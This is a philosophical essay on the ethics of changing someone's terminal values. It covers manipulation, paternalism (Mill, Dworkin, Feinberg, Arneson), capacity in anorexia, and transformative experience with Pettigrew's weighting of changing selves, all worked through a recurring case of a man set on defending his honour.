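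Noggle's standards are harder to apply when people disagree about a terminal value. The uncles think a man should be ashamed of letting an insult pass, while his mother thinks he should be proud of it. Neither side can show that its emotion suits the situation without first settling whether honour is worth fighting for. One way around this may be to use Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy, under which people may appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. The mother can speak of the shame she would feel if her son killed someone, but she should not invoke a hell she doesn't believe in. These conditions are only a minimum, because a sincere fanatic can also meet them.

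Someone can also manipulate with true statements. Patients are apparently more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. A surgeon has to put one figure first, but a surgeon who picks the wording to get consent is using the patient's bias. Leaving things out can be worse. If the uncle tells his nephew about three men who ruined their lives by taking revenge, but not about two others who became local heroes, he withholds facts that the nephew would want to weigh. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to make the prosecution's case, but the nephew does expect his uncle to tell him what he knows.

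Whether a story manipulates someone also depends on context. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) argues that pictures of suffering farm animals can give someone reasons to stop eating meat, provided that both people understand why one is showing them to the other. By the same reasoning, the mother may take her son to a play in which a feud destroys two families. He knows the play is fiction, he can guess why she bought the tickets, and he can say on the way home that real feuds are different. But if she invents a dead school friend who took revenge and regretted it, he will treat a false story as evidence.

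A story can mislead even someone who knows it is fiction, for example when a playwright gives all the good lines to the peacemaker. The man is more likely to notice this if his mother lets him choose the next play.

The danger with the priest is that the man will change because of who is speaking. Galley distinguishes two kinds of deference. In "blunt" deference, the speaker gives a reason but doesn't expect the listener to see why it supports the conclusion. In "subtle" deference, the speaker expects the listener to see why but leaves no room for them to argue back. Galley thinks blunt deference can't result from genuine persuasion, which by definition aims at understanding. Subtle deference can, but Galley objects that the speaker demands to be heard without listening in return.

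Deferring to a doctor about what a drug does is usually sensible, but deferring to a priest about what to want for its own sake is stranger. If the man forgives only because the priest told him to, he may still care about honour as much as before and now also want to obey the priest. He would then go back to wanting revenge if a new priest praised it. But if he has come to see what the old priest saw in forgiveness, he will think the new priest is wrong.

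### When nobody tries to reason with him

Relatives who find manipulation distasteful may decide to say nothing. Galley argues that silence can also be disrespectful. In his example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner. His pregnant waitress, Rebecca, tells him she will refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the science is a government fraud. David has his arguments ready, but he decides that she is incapable of weighing them and says nothing.

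Galley calls this paternalism, in a wider sense than interfering with people for their own good. David doesn't interfere with Rebecca or act for her sake, but he substitutes his judgement of what she can understand for her own. Galley builds on a case from Seana Shiffrin, in which someone is unwilling to help a man with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies too much on help. She respects his judgement if she explains this and persuades him to do it himself, but not if she flatly refuses. Galley says David should assume Rebecca has made a mistake, such as trusting bad sources, rather than that she is beyond reasoning.

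George Tsai has argued almost the opposite, that giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. In his example, Claire has a month to choose between law school and a doctorate in philosophy. Her father Peter doubts that she can think it through, so he immediately presents her with salary figures, placement data and testimonials in favour of law. Tsai thinks that Peter intrudes on a decision she should work out for herself. Galley replies that the fault lies in how Peter does it, because he gives her too much, too soon and with too much certainty, and is not willing to let her change his mind.

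Robertson (1999), in *The Value of Reason*, explains why that willingness matters. At a faculty meeting about funding for graduate students, a colleague kept arguing for a student whom nobody else supported. Someone asked whether he believed in her case or just wanted to be able to tell her he had done his best. The second possibility shocked Robertson, because she had come prepared to find that another student deserved the money more. Borrowing Andrew Oldenquist's phrase, she says that people who reason together risk being "obligated to lose". The mother takes that risk if she is prepared to learn, for example, that the neighbour has been threatening her grandchildren and that her son's anger is not only about honour.

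Galley's argument is convincing about a first attempt but less so about a twentieth, when the mother may have stopped arguing because she is tired and her son has asked her to. Galley accepts that people may decline to argue for reasons unrelated to distrust, such as having no time. He is also wary of "pandering", or appealing to what the other person already cares about to get past a supposed defect in his reasoning. But if Williams is right that reasons have to start from the listener's own motives, the mother has nowhere else to start. She can talk about her son's children without pandering, as long as she believes they are a good reason for him to stop.

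### Questions to ask about a method

A manipulative method can still be the right one to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative trick to keep her away. The trick supports a decision she made for herself and may well be justified, though an honest way to help her would have been better. A trick that gives someone a new terminal value is harder to justify, because it doesn't support a decision that person has already made.

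The table compares three ways of changing the man. The uncle talks to him for a year about their grandfather, who thought honour meant keeping his word. The uncle also admits that their grandfather once broke someone's nose at a wedding. The cousin rings him at night and tells him the lie about his children. The doctor puts the drug in his coffee.

| Question | Uncle's talks | Cousin's calls | Doctor's drug |
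|---|---|---|---|
| Does he know what the other person is trying to do? | Yes | No, he thinks his cousin is confiding in him | No |
| Does he get reasons that he can weigh and reject? | Yes | Only a false one | No |
| Is the other person sincere and open about the facts on both sides? | Yes | No | No |
| Can he answer back and perhaps change the other person's mind? | Yes | No, the cousin hangs up | No |
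| If the method gets around his judgement, did he agree to it beforehand? | It doesn't | No | No |
| Can he question the result later? | Yes | Yes, once he talks to his children | Perhaps not, since he doesn't know about the drug |

Small changes to these cases would alter the answers. If the uncle had hidden the broken nose, he would have been manipulating his nephew too, even though everything he said was true. If the cousin had rung to say, truthfully, that the man's younger son now sleeps with a knife under his pillow, the man's guilt would have been warranted, although the cousin could have waited until morning to call. The doctor's case could change the most. If the man had long wished he could shrug off insults, and had asked for the drug after hearing what it might do to him, it would still act on him without giving him reasons, but he would know what he was taking and why, and he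 could stop.

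## Forcing a change for the person's own good

The man never agreed to the drug in his coffee, but the doctor may offer the paternalistic defence that he is better off for it. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for paternalism. One person must interfere with another's liberty or autonomy, do so without the other's consent, and act only because he believes it will promote the other's good. The interference need not involve force. A doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly, when he drowned slowly in his car, may also be treating her paternalistically.

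A threat to the neighbour would give the doctor a different kind of defence, so suppose for now that the man doesn't mean to hurt anybody. He plans to walk unarmed every evening down the street where the neighbour's brothers live, to show that he isn't afraid of them, though they may kill him.

Soft paternalists would interfere only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows what he is doing. The usual example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If nobody can warn him in time, a soft paternalist would hold him back until he understands the danger, and then let him cross if he still wants to. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop him even then. A soft paternalist could hold back the man with the insulted family until he has heard that the brothers have bought a rifle, but would then have to let him go.

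### Mill's principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. The person's own good, "either physical or moral", is never a sufficient reason for compulsion, though it is a good reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him". The mother may tearfully beg her son to stay at home, but not lock him in. Mill counted the pressure of public opinion as a kind of compulsion, so he would also have objected if she had got the whole district to shun her son until he gave in.

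Hudlin (1985), in *Antipaternalism and John Stuart Mill*, defends the principle and points out that it forbids less than people often think. The principle does not protect children, or adults who don't know what they are doing. Mill could not decide whether society may punish people who tempt others to harm themselves, for example by gambling. The uncles who urge the man to take his walk might fall into this group.

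Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) separates Mill's two grounds for the principle. The first is a practical calculation that when society interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. Ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and they care more about how their lives go. Society has to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. The second ground is that choosing has a value of its own, whatever a person chooses. Mill writes that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode".

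Dworkin thinks that weighing the harm and good done by compulsion can support only a presumption against paternalism, because the balance depends on the facts. Compulsion sometimes plainly does more good than harm, as when it keeps someone from taking heroin. Dworkin also quotes H. L. A. Hart's complaint that Mill gave the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man with fairly fixed desires.

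Mill himself allowed exceptions when he wrote about government and the economy. He thought people are poor judges of things that improve character, because those who most need to be made wiser and better "usually desire it least". This seems especially true of terminal values, since a cruel man is unlikely to notice that he lacks kindness. But Mill was discussing all government intervention, including kinds that coerce nobody. For example, a town could use his point to justify paying for a priest to visit the cruel man, while leaving the man free to refuse the visit.

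The argument from the value of choice is stronger, though Dworkin thinks it permits more paternalism than Mill admitted. Mill would not let anyone sell himself into slavery, and Dworkin thinks this is mainly because the contract would destroy the person's freedom to make later choices. Interference can then be justified if it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person. Death also ends all later choices, so this reasoning might seem to allow the mother to lock her son in. But it would also allow her to keep him off mountains, and Dworkin accepts that people are entitled to take some very great risks with their lives.

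### Dworkin's insurance policy

Dworkin calls paternalism "pure" if it restricts only the people it is meant to protect, as a seat-belt law does. It is "impure" if it also restricts others. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers, who could protect themselves by not smoking. People who breathe a factory's fumes have no such choice, so a ban on pollution is not paternalistic. Dworkin suggests that impure paternalism may need better reasons, because some of the people it restricts get nothing in return. A court order that protected the nephew by forbidding his uncles to goad him would be impure.

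Some laws look paternalistic but give effect to the judgement of the people they bind. Workers who all want a shorter week, for example, may be unable to get it unless the law binds everyone. Dworkin similarly argues that without a ban on duelling, many men might have to prove their courage in ways they would rather avoid. A ban on walks past an enemy's house could likewise give reluctant men an excuse to stay in. It would not help a man in this way if he wanted to take the walk for its own sake.

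Dworkin bases his justification of real paternalism on consent. Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later begged for release, so they did not wrong him by keeping him tied. Most people have given no such order, but they know that they are sometimes irrational, ignorant or weak. Dworkin argues that fully rational people would agree to give the state limited powers over them, as a kind of insurance.

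He thinks they would want protection from decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible, such as taking a highly addictive drug, and from decisions made under extreme pressure. He suggests that nobody would accept an absolute ban on suicide, but that people might accept a compulsory waiting period. He also imagines a board that would have to meet the person who wants to die but could not forbid the suicide. That person would choose one of the board's members.

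Another kind of decision involves dangers that people fail to appreciate. Dworkin describes three smokers. The first does not know the risks and needs only information. The second knows them and wants to stop but lacks the willpower, so compulsion would help him do what he already wants. The third knows the figures but gives them too little weight because the illness is years away. Forcing him to stop imposes a decision on him, although he might have made the same one if he had weighed the risks accurately.

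Because lawmakers can also be ignorant or malicious, Dworkin adds two limits. The authorities must produce strong evidence of the harm and its probability, and they must use the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive. Under these limits, a judge might order the man to wait a week after the insult before taking his first walk. If he still wants to go when he has calmed down and knows about the rifle, Dworkin's argument probably no longer justifies stopping him.

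### Voluntary choices that go badly

According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Joel Feinberg held that the criminal law may never restrict someone merely to protect him from a sufficiently voluntary choice. A choice is less voluntary if it rests on a factual mistake or bad reasoning, or if the person makes it under duress, in a state that makes clear thinking difficult, or without much care. The larger and more permanent the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be.

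Feinberg compares a person's authority over his life to a nation's sovereignty. The life a person risks "belongs to him and to no one else", so he must be the one to decide what happens to it, as long as he does not endanger others. A foolish choice can still be voluntary. The soft paternalist checks whether the choice is really the person's own and, if it is, respects it.

Arneson argues against this with the case of Tom, the "Pouting Young Adult". Tom has suffered a disappointment, such as losing a job or a girlfriend, or finding that someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. He decides to kill himself to express his displeasure. He is not mentally ill, and he knows that he would get over it if he lived, but he has no interest in doing so now. Feinberg's view implies that Tom has a right to kill himself and that it would be wrong to stop him by force, which Arneson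 finds incredible.

Arneson also denies that any right could be absolute, because a restriction may limit someone's self-determination very little and save them from something terrible. His example is a law that makes hikers wear bright red in the hunting season. Feinberg defends such laws by pointing to hospital bills, the distress of hunters who shoot somebody, and careless hikers who have not thought about the danger. In Arneson's version, every hiker knows the risk and carries insurance, and the hunters feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is sensible, because it keeps reckless young people from being shot.

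Arneson's other argument is about fairness. Some people, through no fault of their own, are bad at making choices. Paternalistic laws do little for good choosers, who would have chosen well anyway, but can greatly help bad choosers, who are on average worse off to begin with. He therefore suspects that opposition to paternalism is "an ideology of the good choosers".

It would be hard to read about Tom and want everyone to stand aside.

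Even so, his case supports forcing a change in values less than it may seem to. His friends would only have to restrain him until the disappointment passed, without changing what he cares about, and he would then probably want to live for reasons of his own.

Arneson's point about degrees also counts against forcing someone to change his values. He contrasts a seat-belt law, which hardly affects anyone's control over his life, with a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice. Honour shapes how the man dresses, whom he marries and what he can forgive, so taking it from him would be much closer to the theocracy than to the seat-belt law.

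### When the ends are the target

A seat-belt law usually serves ends the driver already has. He wants to stay safe, and he leaves the belt off because he is lazy or underestimates the danger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, a "weak" paternalist would interfere only with badly chosen means to a person's ends, while a "strong" paternalist would also interfere with mistaken ends. If a motorcyclist really prefers the wind in his hair to his safety, only a strong paternalist would make him wear a helmet.

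Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the man values the honour he would gain from a walk at 10 and counts his own death as a loss of 40. If r is the chance that the brothers kill him, then:

EV(walk) = 10 − 40r

He thinks r is 0.2, so the walk is worth 2 to him. If r is really 0.5, the walk is worth −10, and someone who stops him spares him a loss of 10 by his own values. But if he is right about the risk, he loses 2 by being stopped. Suppose he is right, and the doctor's drug removes his concern for honour. He stays at home contentedly, because the walk is now worth −8 to him, but by the values he had that morning he has still lost 2. The drug benefits him only if we measure the gain by some other standard, and choosing that standard is a separate problem.

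Several of the usual justifications therefore fail when the change is to a person's ends. Factual error is a partial exception. Arneson notes that a false belief can sustain a basic desire, and that even Feinberg could allow others to restrain someone until they have corrected the belief. If the man wants to take the walk only because he wrongly believes that his dying father asked him to, his mother may hold him back while she finds the letter that proves otherwise. She doesn't need a drug to change his desire, though, because learning the truth will change it.

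Consent given in advance can also justify a change of ends. If the man had asked his doctor to cure him of his concern for honour, and to ignore him if he wavered, he would be in roughly the position of Odysseus. If he made no such request, Dworkin has to rely on what rational people would accept, and he warns that arguments about what they would accept may really be disagreements about values.

Dworkin is tempted to go further with a driver who knows all the risks but says that the bother of fastening a belt outweighs them. He suspects that this driver has an "evaluative delusion", comparable to believing that one will float after jumping out of a window. He expects that the driver's weighting is inconsistent with the rest of his plans, and that after a crash the driver would admit the bother had not been so bad. This is plausible because almost nobody cares that much about the bother of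 a seat belt. As Dworkin recognises, it is much less plausible for a Christian Scientist who would rather die than accept a blood transfusion, because her refusal may be the choice most consistent with the rest of her plans. The man's honour is more like her faith than like the driver's laziness.

People probably would not buy insurance against their own terminal values. A monk, a chess grandmaster and a man of honour would each fear that officials would change his values first. They might agree to a narrower policy that let doctors restore their old values if a disease, an injury or a manipulator had replaced them. Gandhi would sign it because it would protect him if someone slipped him the murder pill, and it would also cover Sally, whom the psychologists turned into a killer overnight. It would not let doctors change the man of honour, who has cared about honour since he was a boy, because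 he took out the policy to protect himself against such changes.

Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, similarly asks whether a person's present judgement is mistaken by a standard from within that person's own outlook or from outside it. In his main example, Mr R., who was paralysed in a riding accident, has full mental capacity and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. A young doctor thinks the trauma has cut Mr R. off from the values he has long lived by.

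If she is right, temporarily refusing his request would protect what he really values. Ben-Moshe finds this easier to justify than giving a Jehovah's Witness blood on the grounds that most of society thinks his religion is false. Refusing is easier still to justify if Mr R. could come to agree with the doctor by thinking it over, rather than through a non-rational conversion. But the doctors should avoid any method that undermines his ability to deliberate. If he talks it through over a long period and still wants to die, they should accept that this may be what he really wants.

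The danger is that anyone can claim to know another person's true self. Ben-Moshe wants doctors to keep explaining their reasons to others who can hold them to account, and looks for evidence of the true self in what the person used to value or in conflicts among his present values. The mother could make such a case if her son had been easy-going until last spring. If he has always been like this, she may be describing the son she would have preferred rather than his true self.

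Hard paternalism is the only justification that doesn't depend on the person's existing ends. Arneson holds that some lives are better than others, whatever the people living them think, and that everyone has a duty to make something worthwhile of their life, for themselves or for others. He would consider coercion only where someone is failing egregiously, and he counts autonomy as a large part of a good life. A defender of the drug would therefore have to show that the man's life is wretched by a standard more trustworthy than his own, and that he would gain more than he lost by having someone else choose his ends. The man has a job, children and a dangerous evening habit, and his life is not nearly bad enough to meet that test.

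### A better character as a benefit

The doctor might instead argue that the man would be a better person without his pride, and that being a better person is itself good for him. Gerald Dworkin, who wrote an article on the subject in 2005, calls such reasoning moral paternalism. His encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who wants to stop a prostitute from working because he thinks selling sex corrupts her, even though she earns a decent living and is safe from disease.

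He distinguishes improving a person's character so that her life goes better from making her a better person even if her life goes no better. It is hard to see how the second aim could be for her benefit. Both aims differ from legal moralism, the view that the law may ban an activity just because it is wrong. A legal moralist might support banning a bar contest in which customers throw a man with dwarfism, who is paid and well padded, without claiming that the contest harms his body or character.

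The philosopher Steven Wall defends the first aim. His argument, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reconstructs it, is roughly that if the criminal law may promote people's wellbeing, and bad character damages their wellbeing, then the law may also protect their character. Wall accepts that other considerations can outweigh this. According to Arneson's 2025 review, *Enforcing Morality*, Wall's later book extends the defence to norms about which character traits people should cultivate in themselves.

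Whether forcing someone to become a better person can be for his own good depends largely on whether bad character is bad for the person who has it. Often it is, for ordinary reasons. A cruel man may lose his friends, and someone who wants to spare him loneliness doesn't have to believe that good character is itself good for him. That belief matters only when the cruel man is contented, healthy and popular. Some people will still think he is missing something, but he will disagree, and no fact about his health or friendships will settle the matter.

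According to Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) objected that making people live by someone else's judgement about values damages their moral authenticity. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) replies that Dworkin concentrates too much on profound convictions. People hold many convictions without much reflection, and the law inevitably helps to shape them. This is a fair answer in the case of a man who tells cruel jokes because his workmates do, but it offers little help with someone who has thought about honour all his life and is ready to die for it.

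Conly (2018) makes a more modest argument in *Moral Paternalism*: if the state may help people protect their health, it may also help them live up to their moral values. She thinks people are better off when they achieve what they themselves value, and most people value more than their own comfort. They care about the hungry and the climate, but they fail to act on these values for the same reasons that they fail to save for old age. A photograph of one starving child moves them more than accurate figures about millions. They deplore global warming but keep buying cars that use too much petrol out of habit.

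She suggests that the state could require everyone above a certain income to give a percentage to charity, while letting them choose the cause, such as a local shelter or an environmental group. A law might also remove the common excuse that one person's efforts make no difference. Someone who cares about the climate may do nothing for that reason, but her sacrifice is worthwhile if the law requires everyone to contribute.

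A critic could object that forced generosity has no moral worth. Conly answers that a person who signs up for a monthly donation so that she won't have to decide each time is acting well, though she has given herself fewer chances to choose. She thinks the same can be true of someone who endorses a law that compels her. This seems right about people who endorse the law, but they are hard to identify. A man who says he cares about the poor and gives nothing may be disorganised, or he may care more about his holidays. Conly accepts that compelling him for his own sake would be unjustified in the second case, but a general law would compel both kinds of people.

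Her argument does not justify forcing people to change their ends, and she doesn't intend it to. In an earlier book, which Ben-Moshe quotes, she says that paternalistic interference must reflect people's "actual values, not the values we might like them to have". If the man had already decided that his children mattered more than his honour, but kept setting out in a temper anyway, her approach could justify a friend in hiding his boots. If he has weighed the two and put honour first, she gives nobody a reason to change him. She would not help someone pursue a terrible aim, such as a Nazi's, but her reason would be to protect other people.

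### Anorexia and the values of an illness

Doctors already face a version of this problem with anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people may starve themselves to death. Many patients value thinness above work, friends and health, and refuse treatment because it would make them gain weight. Doctors sometimes detain these patients and, in severe cases, feed them through a tube. Yet they generally respect the refusal of a Jehovah's Witness who will die without a blood transfusion. Gadsby (2025), in *Pathologizing Values*, asks what could justify the difference.

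One answer, from the philosopher and clinician Jacinta Tan, is that the value a patient with anorexia places on thinness belongs to the illness and not to the patient. On this view, a patient may understand every medical fact and still be unable to decide freely, because a value that isn't her own interferes with her decision. Tan and her colleagues argue from evidence that such intense concern with thinness occurs almost only in people with the diagnosis, is absent before the illness and after recovery, and grows stronger as the illness gets worse.

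Many psychiatrists seem to agree. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2008), 72 per cent of those surveyed said that a refusal of treatment is due to the anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes. Some patients describe something similar. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, one woman says she has lost track of what she values. Another says she cannot pursue her great passion because "I let food and thinness get in the way".

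Gadsby objects that the pattern is partly a product of the definition. Anyone who valued thinness that intensely would lose weight and therefore receive the diagnosis. He compares "drapetomania", a mental illness that some nineteenth-century doctors in the American South attributed to enslaved people who tried to escape. The supposed symptom was a strong desire for freedom, so the desire and the diagnosis were bound to occur together. If occurring together with a diagnosis were enough to make a value pathological, a clinician could disqualify any unwelcome value by defining a disorder with that value as a symptom.

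Tan can partly reply that the desire for freedom was not confined to people with the diagnosis, since people who had never been enslaved valued freedom just as much. An enslaved man's wish to be free also didn't begin with an illness or disappear when he recovered from one. But a value that appears late and suddenly is not necessarily a symptom, since a religious conversion can produce one too. Tan needs evidence that something other than the patient's own judgement produced the value and sustains it. Starvation could plausibly do this, because it affects the brain. If a patient's interest in thinness fades as she regains weight, before anyone has argued with her about it, that is better evidence than her diagnosis.

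Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, others may decide for a person in her best interests if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. An unwise decision does not by itself show that she lacks capacity. This is close to soft paternalism, since the test depends on how she decides and not on the merits of her choice.

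Some patients fail such a test because of what they believe. People with anorexia often perceive their bodies as much larger than they are. Gadsby quotes a patient from one of Tan's interviews who had heard about the risk of death but did not think it applied to her: "you have to be really thin to die, and I'm fat". She has made a factual mistake, like the man on the bridge, and a doctor can override her refusal without taking a view on the value of thinness. According to *First, do no harm*, patients can often recite the risks of refusing treatment without appreciating that the risks apply to them, so a clinician has to check more than whether they know the facts.

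Other patients do not make this mistake, and many have capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia who had been ill for an average of more than eight years. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the complaint that some assessments are circular because they infer incapacity from the illness itself.

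A patient's rights may also depend on her doctor's opinions about values. For *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) gave physicians in three countries a description of a patient who refused treatment. In Japan, 23 per cent thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide, as did 32 per cent in the United Kingdom and 35 per cent in the United States. Physicians who thought so put significantly more weight on pathological values.

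*The ability to value* argues that clinicians should assess whether a patient can value things in the way a decision requires, and should not decide which values are correct. Many patients want both to be thin and to live. A clinician can ask such a patient how she plans to reconcile the two. If she can't keep both in mind long enough to answer, or if her fear of food ends every attempt, she is having trouble weighing her own values, and the clinician can conclude this without supplying any. But conflict alone is weak evidence of such trouble, since most people feel it when they face a hard choice.

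A woman of twenty has had anorexia since she was eighteen, wants to finish her degree, and believes she is too fat to die. Feeding her against her will can be soft paternalism, because it gives her time to recover the ability to decide. If her old interests return with her weight, the treatment will have restored ends she had before. The case is much harder if the patient is forty-five, has been ill for most of her life, understands that she is dying, and says that thinness is part of who she is. There may be no healthy adult self for her doctors to restore. If she has capacity and they feed her for her own good, that is hard paternalism, and they should defend it as such instead of attributing her refusal to the illness.

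The doctor with the coffee has even less justification. Nobody can identify a disease in the man independently of his concern for honour, and there was no earlier period when he cared about other things instead. The man also knows how many brothers there are and that they own a rifle. If the doctor still thinks the man should stay at home, he can tell him so.

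## Whose values measure the gain, and whether later approval counts

Suppose the doctor drugs the man's coffee anyway. A year later the man has lost all interest in honour and spends his evenings with his children. When the doctor confesses, the man thanks him, though before the first dose he would have called such a life a disgrace. With invented numbers, the unchanged life rates 6 and the changed life 2 by his old values, but 1 and 9 by his new ones. The drug therefore made his life 4 points worse by his old values and 8 points better by his new ones. If the doctor claims to have acted for the man's good, he has to explain which values he is using to measure it.

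### What makes a life good for someone

On a desire theory of wellbeing, a person's life goes well if he gets what he wants. But the man wants different things before and after the drug. The drug harmed him if only his earlier desires count, though it may have helped him if each desire counts for as long as he has it, because he now wants the life he has. On the second view, however, anyone could benefit people by giving them desires that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates an intense desire for another dose every morning. Hardly anyone would want to start taking it, even with a lifetime's free supply to satisfy that desire.

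Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, so they can compare the two lives without choosing between the two sets of values. On their view, the drug was good for the man if his evenings are happier than before. But his own opinion of his life matters only where it affects his happiness. If he said he would rather be honourable and miserable, a hedonist would have to reply that he is wrong about what is good for him.

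Objective theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. The doctor could argue that time with one's children is good in this way and a feud is not. But someone has to decide which goods to list and how to rank them. Frankena's list includes both friendship and honour, and the uncles would put honour first. The doctor would then be arguing with them about the list, and the man's own opinion would matter little.

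Anyone who thinks the man's own ratings should count for something still has to decide what to do when they conflict.

### Judging a life from outside it

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can rate some changes in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains her view that an experience can transform someone in two ways. It transforms a person epistemically if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this otherwise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit. An experience transforms a person personally if it changes her core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, which does both.

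A person choosing by expected utility needs a value for each outcome, but Paul thinks a childless person can't work out what parenthood would be worth to her. The man's score of 2 may be a poor guess for the same reason, since he has never walked past a smirking neighbour without minding and may not know what that is like.

Some philosophers think people can know more than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa describe a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems reasonable to look. Paul replies that this choice does not rest on what the experience is like, and that people should make choices this personal by their own values, not other people's.

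The box is also a poor model for the drug, because the drug pleases people by changing what they want. Their reports are therefore worth much less to someone who doesn't want to change. A hundred former men of honour can tell the man that they are content and that he will be too, but he already believes that, and it is part of what he objects to.

The later man may not be a reliable judge of the two lives, even though he has lived both. He may remember that he cared about honour but no longer feel why, much as an adult remembers crying over a lost toy.

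### Weighting past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose on behalf of all his past, present and future selves. In *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023), each self scores the possible lives by its own values, and the person takes a weighted average of the scores.

A simple version applies both sets of the man's values to both lives. If the old values have weight w and the new ones have weight 1 − w, then:

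Unchanged life = 6w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 5w

Changed life = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

The change is better only if 9 − 7w is greater than 1 + 5w, which means w must be below 2/3. If the two sets of values count equally, w is 1/2, and taking the drug scores 5.5 while not taking it scores 3.5.

Pettigrew's own rule is less favourable to the drug, because it counts only the selves who exist in the life being scored. If nobody drugs the man, no later self will despise the feud, so every self scores the unchanged life 6 and its average is 6 whatever the weights are. The changed life still averages 9 − 7w, so it is now better only if w is below 3/7. With equal weights, it averages 5.5 and the unchanged life is better. This rule seems fairer, since the man shouldn't have to justify himself to a later self who will exist only if the doctor gives him the drug.

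The weights are partly up to the person. Pettigrew thinks people should normally give every self some weight, and may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them or to future selves whom the decision will affect most. They can give less to a self they hardly recognise, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. The man could therefore give less weight to the contented father he would become, or ignore him altogether if he finds forgiveness contemptible.

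Pettigrew first developed the proposal for a person's own big decisions, and later applied it to nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. His test is that the weighted scores must favour the nudge both before and after it. Suppose the man always gives 3/4 of the weight to whichever self he is at the time. The changed life then scores 3.75 beforehand, well below 6, and 7.25 afterwards. The drug fails the test because the scores favour it only afterwards. A forced change should meet at least as high a standard as a nudge.

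The test also catches some changes that a person would welcome both before and after. In one of Pettigrew's cases, someone scores becoming a parent 128 and staying childless 120. If he adopts a child, his enthusiasm for life in general will collapse, and he will score them 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood before and after, but with 3/4 of the weight on his present self, parenthood scores 99. Staying childless scores 120, because his values would not change.

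It is harder to accept that the weighting could let a doctor justify almost any change by making the patient ecstatic about it. Suppose a stronger drug made the man so delighted with his new life that he scored it 30. Even with 3/4 of the weight on his old values, the changed life would score 9, and the drug would pass both before and after the change. The man could protect himself by giving that later self very little weight, but he would then be using the weights to refuse the change.

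According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests he must balance, when he should be able to think of them as himself.

### Whether the two scales match

Paul also objects that the method assumes the scores are comparable. As with the woman choosing between Cardiff and Bangkok, a person's choices between gambles show how far apart the outcomes are relative to one another, but they do not fix the size of the units or the position of zero. Scores of 0.5 and 4.5, or 2 and 18, would describe the man's new preferences just as well as 1 and 9. With the simple version of the weighting, halving the new scores lowers the threshold for w from 2/3 to 1/2, and doubling them raises it to 4/5.

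The position of zero also matters under Pettigrew's rule. Adding 10 to both new scores raises the threshold from 3/7 to 13/17, because the new values affect only the average for the changed life.

One way to match the scales is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew (2018) rejects this in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of a book, using the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse tortures. Each new worst outcome is scored 0, which raises the score of everything between it and the best outcome. A lemon ice cream then counts as worth more to Michael just because he has imagined a worse torture.

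Another way is to find something that matters as much to a person as it did before. Aneri, who becomes a police officer and comes to value conformity more, may still prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla by the same amount. That difference could serve as a common unit. Pettigrew thinks a refinement of this idea works. It is more plausible for a modest change like Aneri's than for the man, who has lost the thing he cared about most. He may say he likes sugar in his coffee as much as ever, but small pleasures may matter more to him now that honour doesn't. The threshold of 2/3 therefore helps show how the argument works, but no doctor could measure it in a patient.

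### Approval that the change itself produces

The doctor may prefer the simpler defence that the man thanked him. Dworkin uses later approval in his account of how parents may treat children. A father who makes his daughter go to school is betting that she will eventually see he was right. Dworkin calls this later approval "future-oriented consent" and treats it as a moral limit on what parents may do, because they have to aim at what the child will come to welcome.

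The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used a similar test for nudges, asking whether people would judge themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that a nudge can change the values people use to make that judgment. Pettigrew gives the example of a government that nudges a contentedly childless person into adopting. The person comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, but only because it changed what they value.

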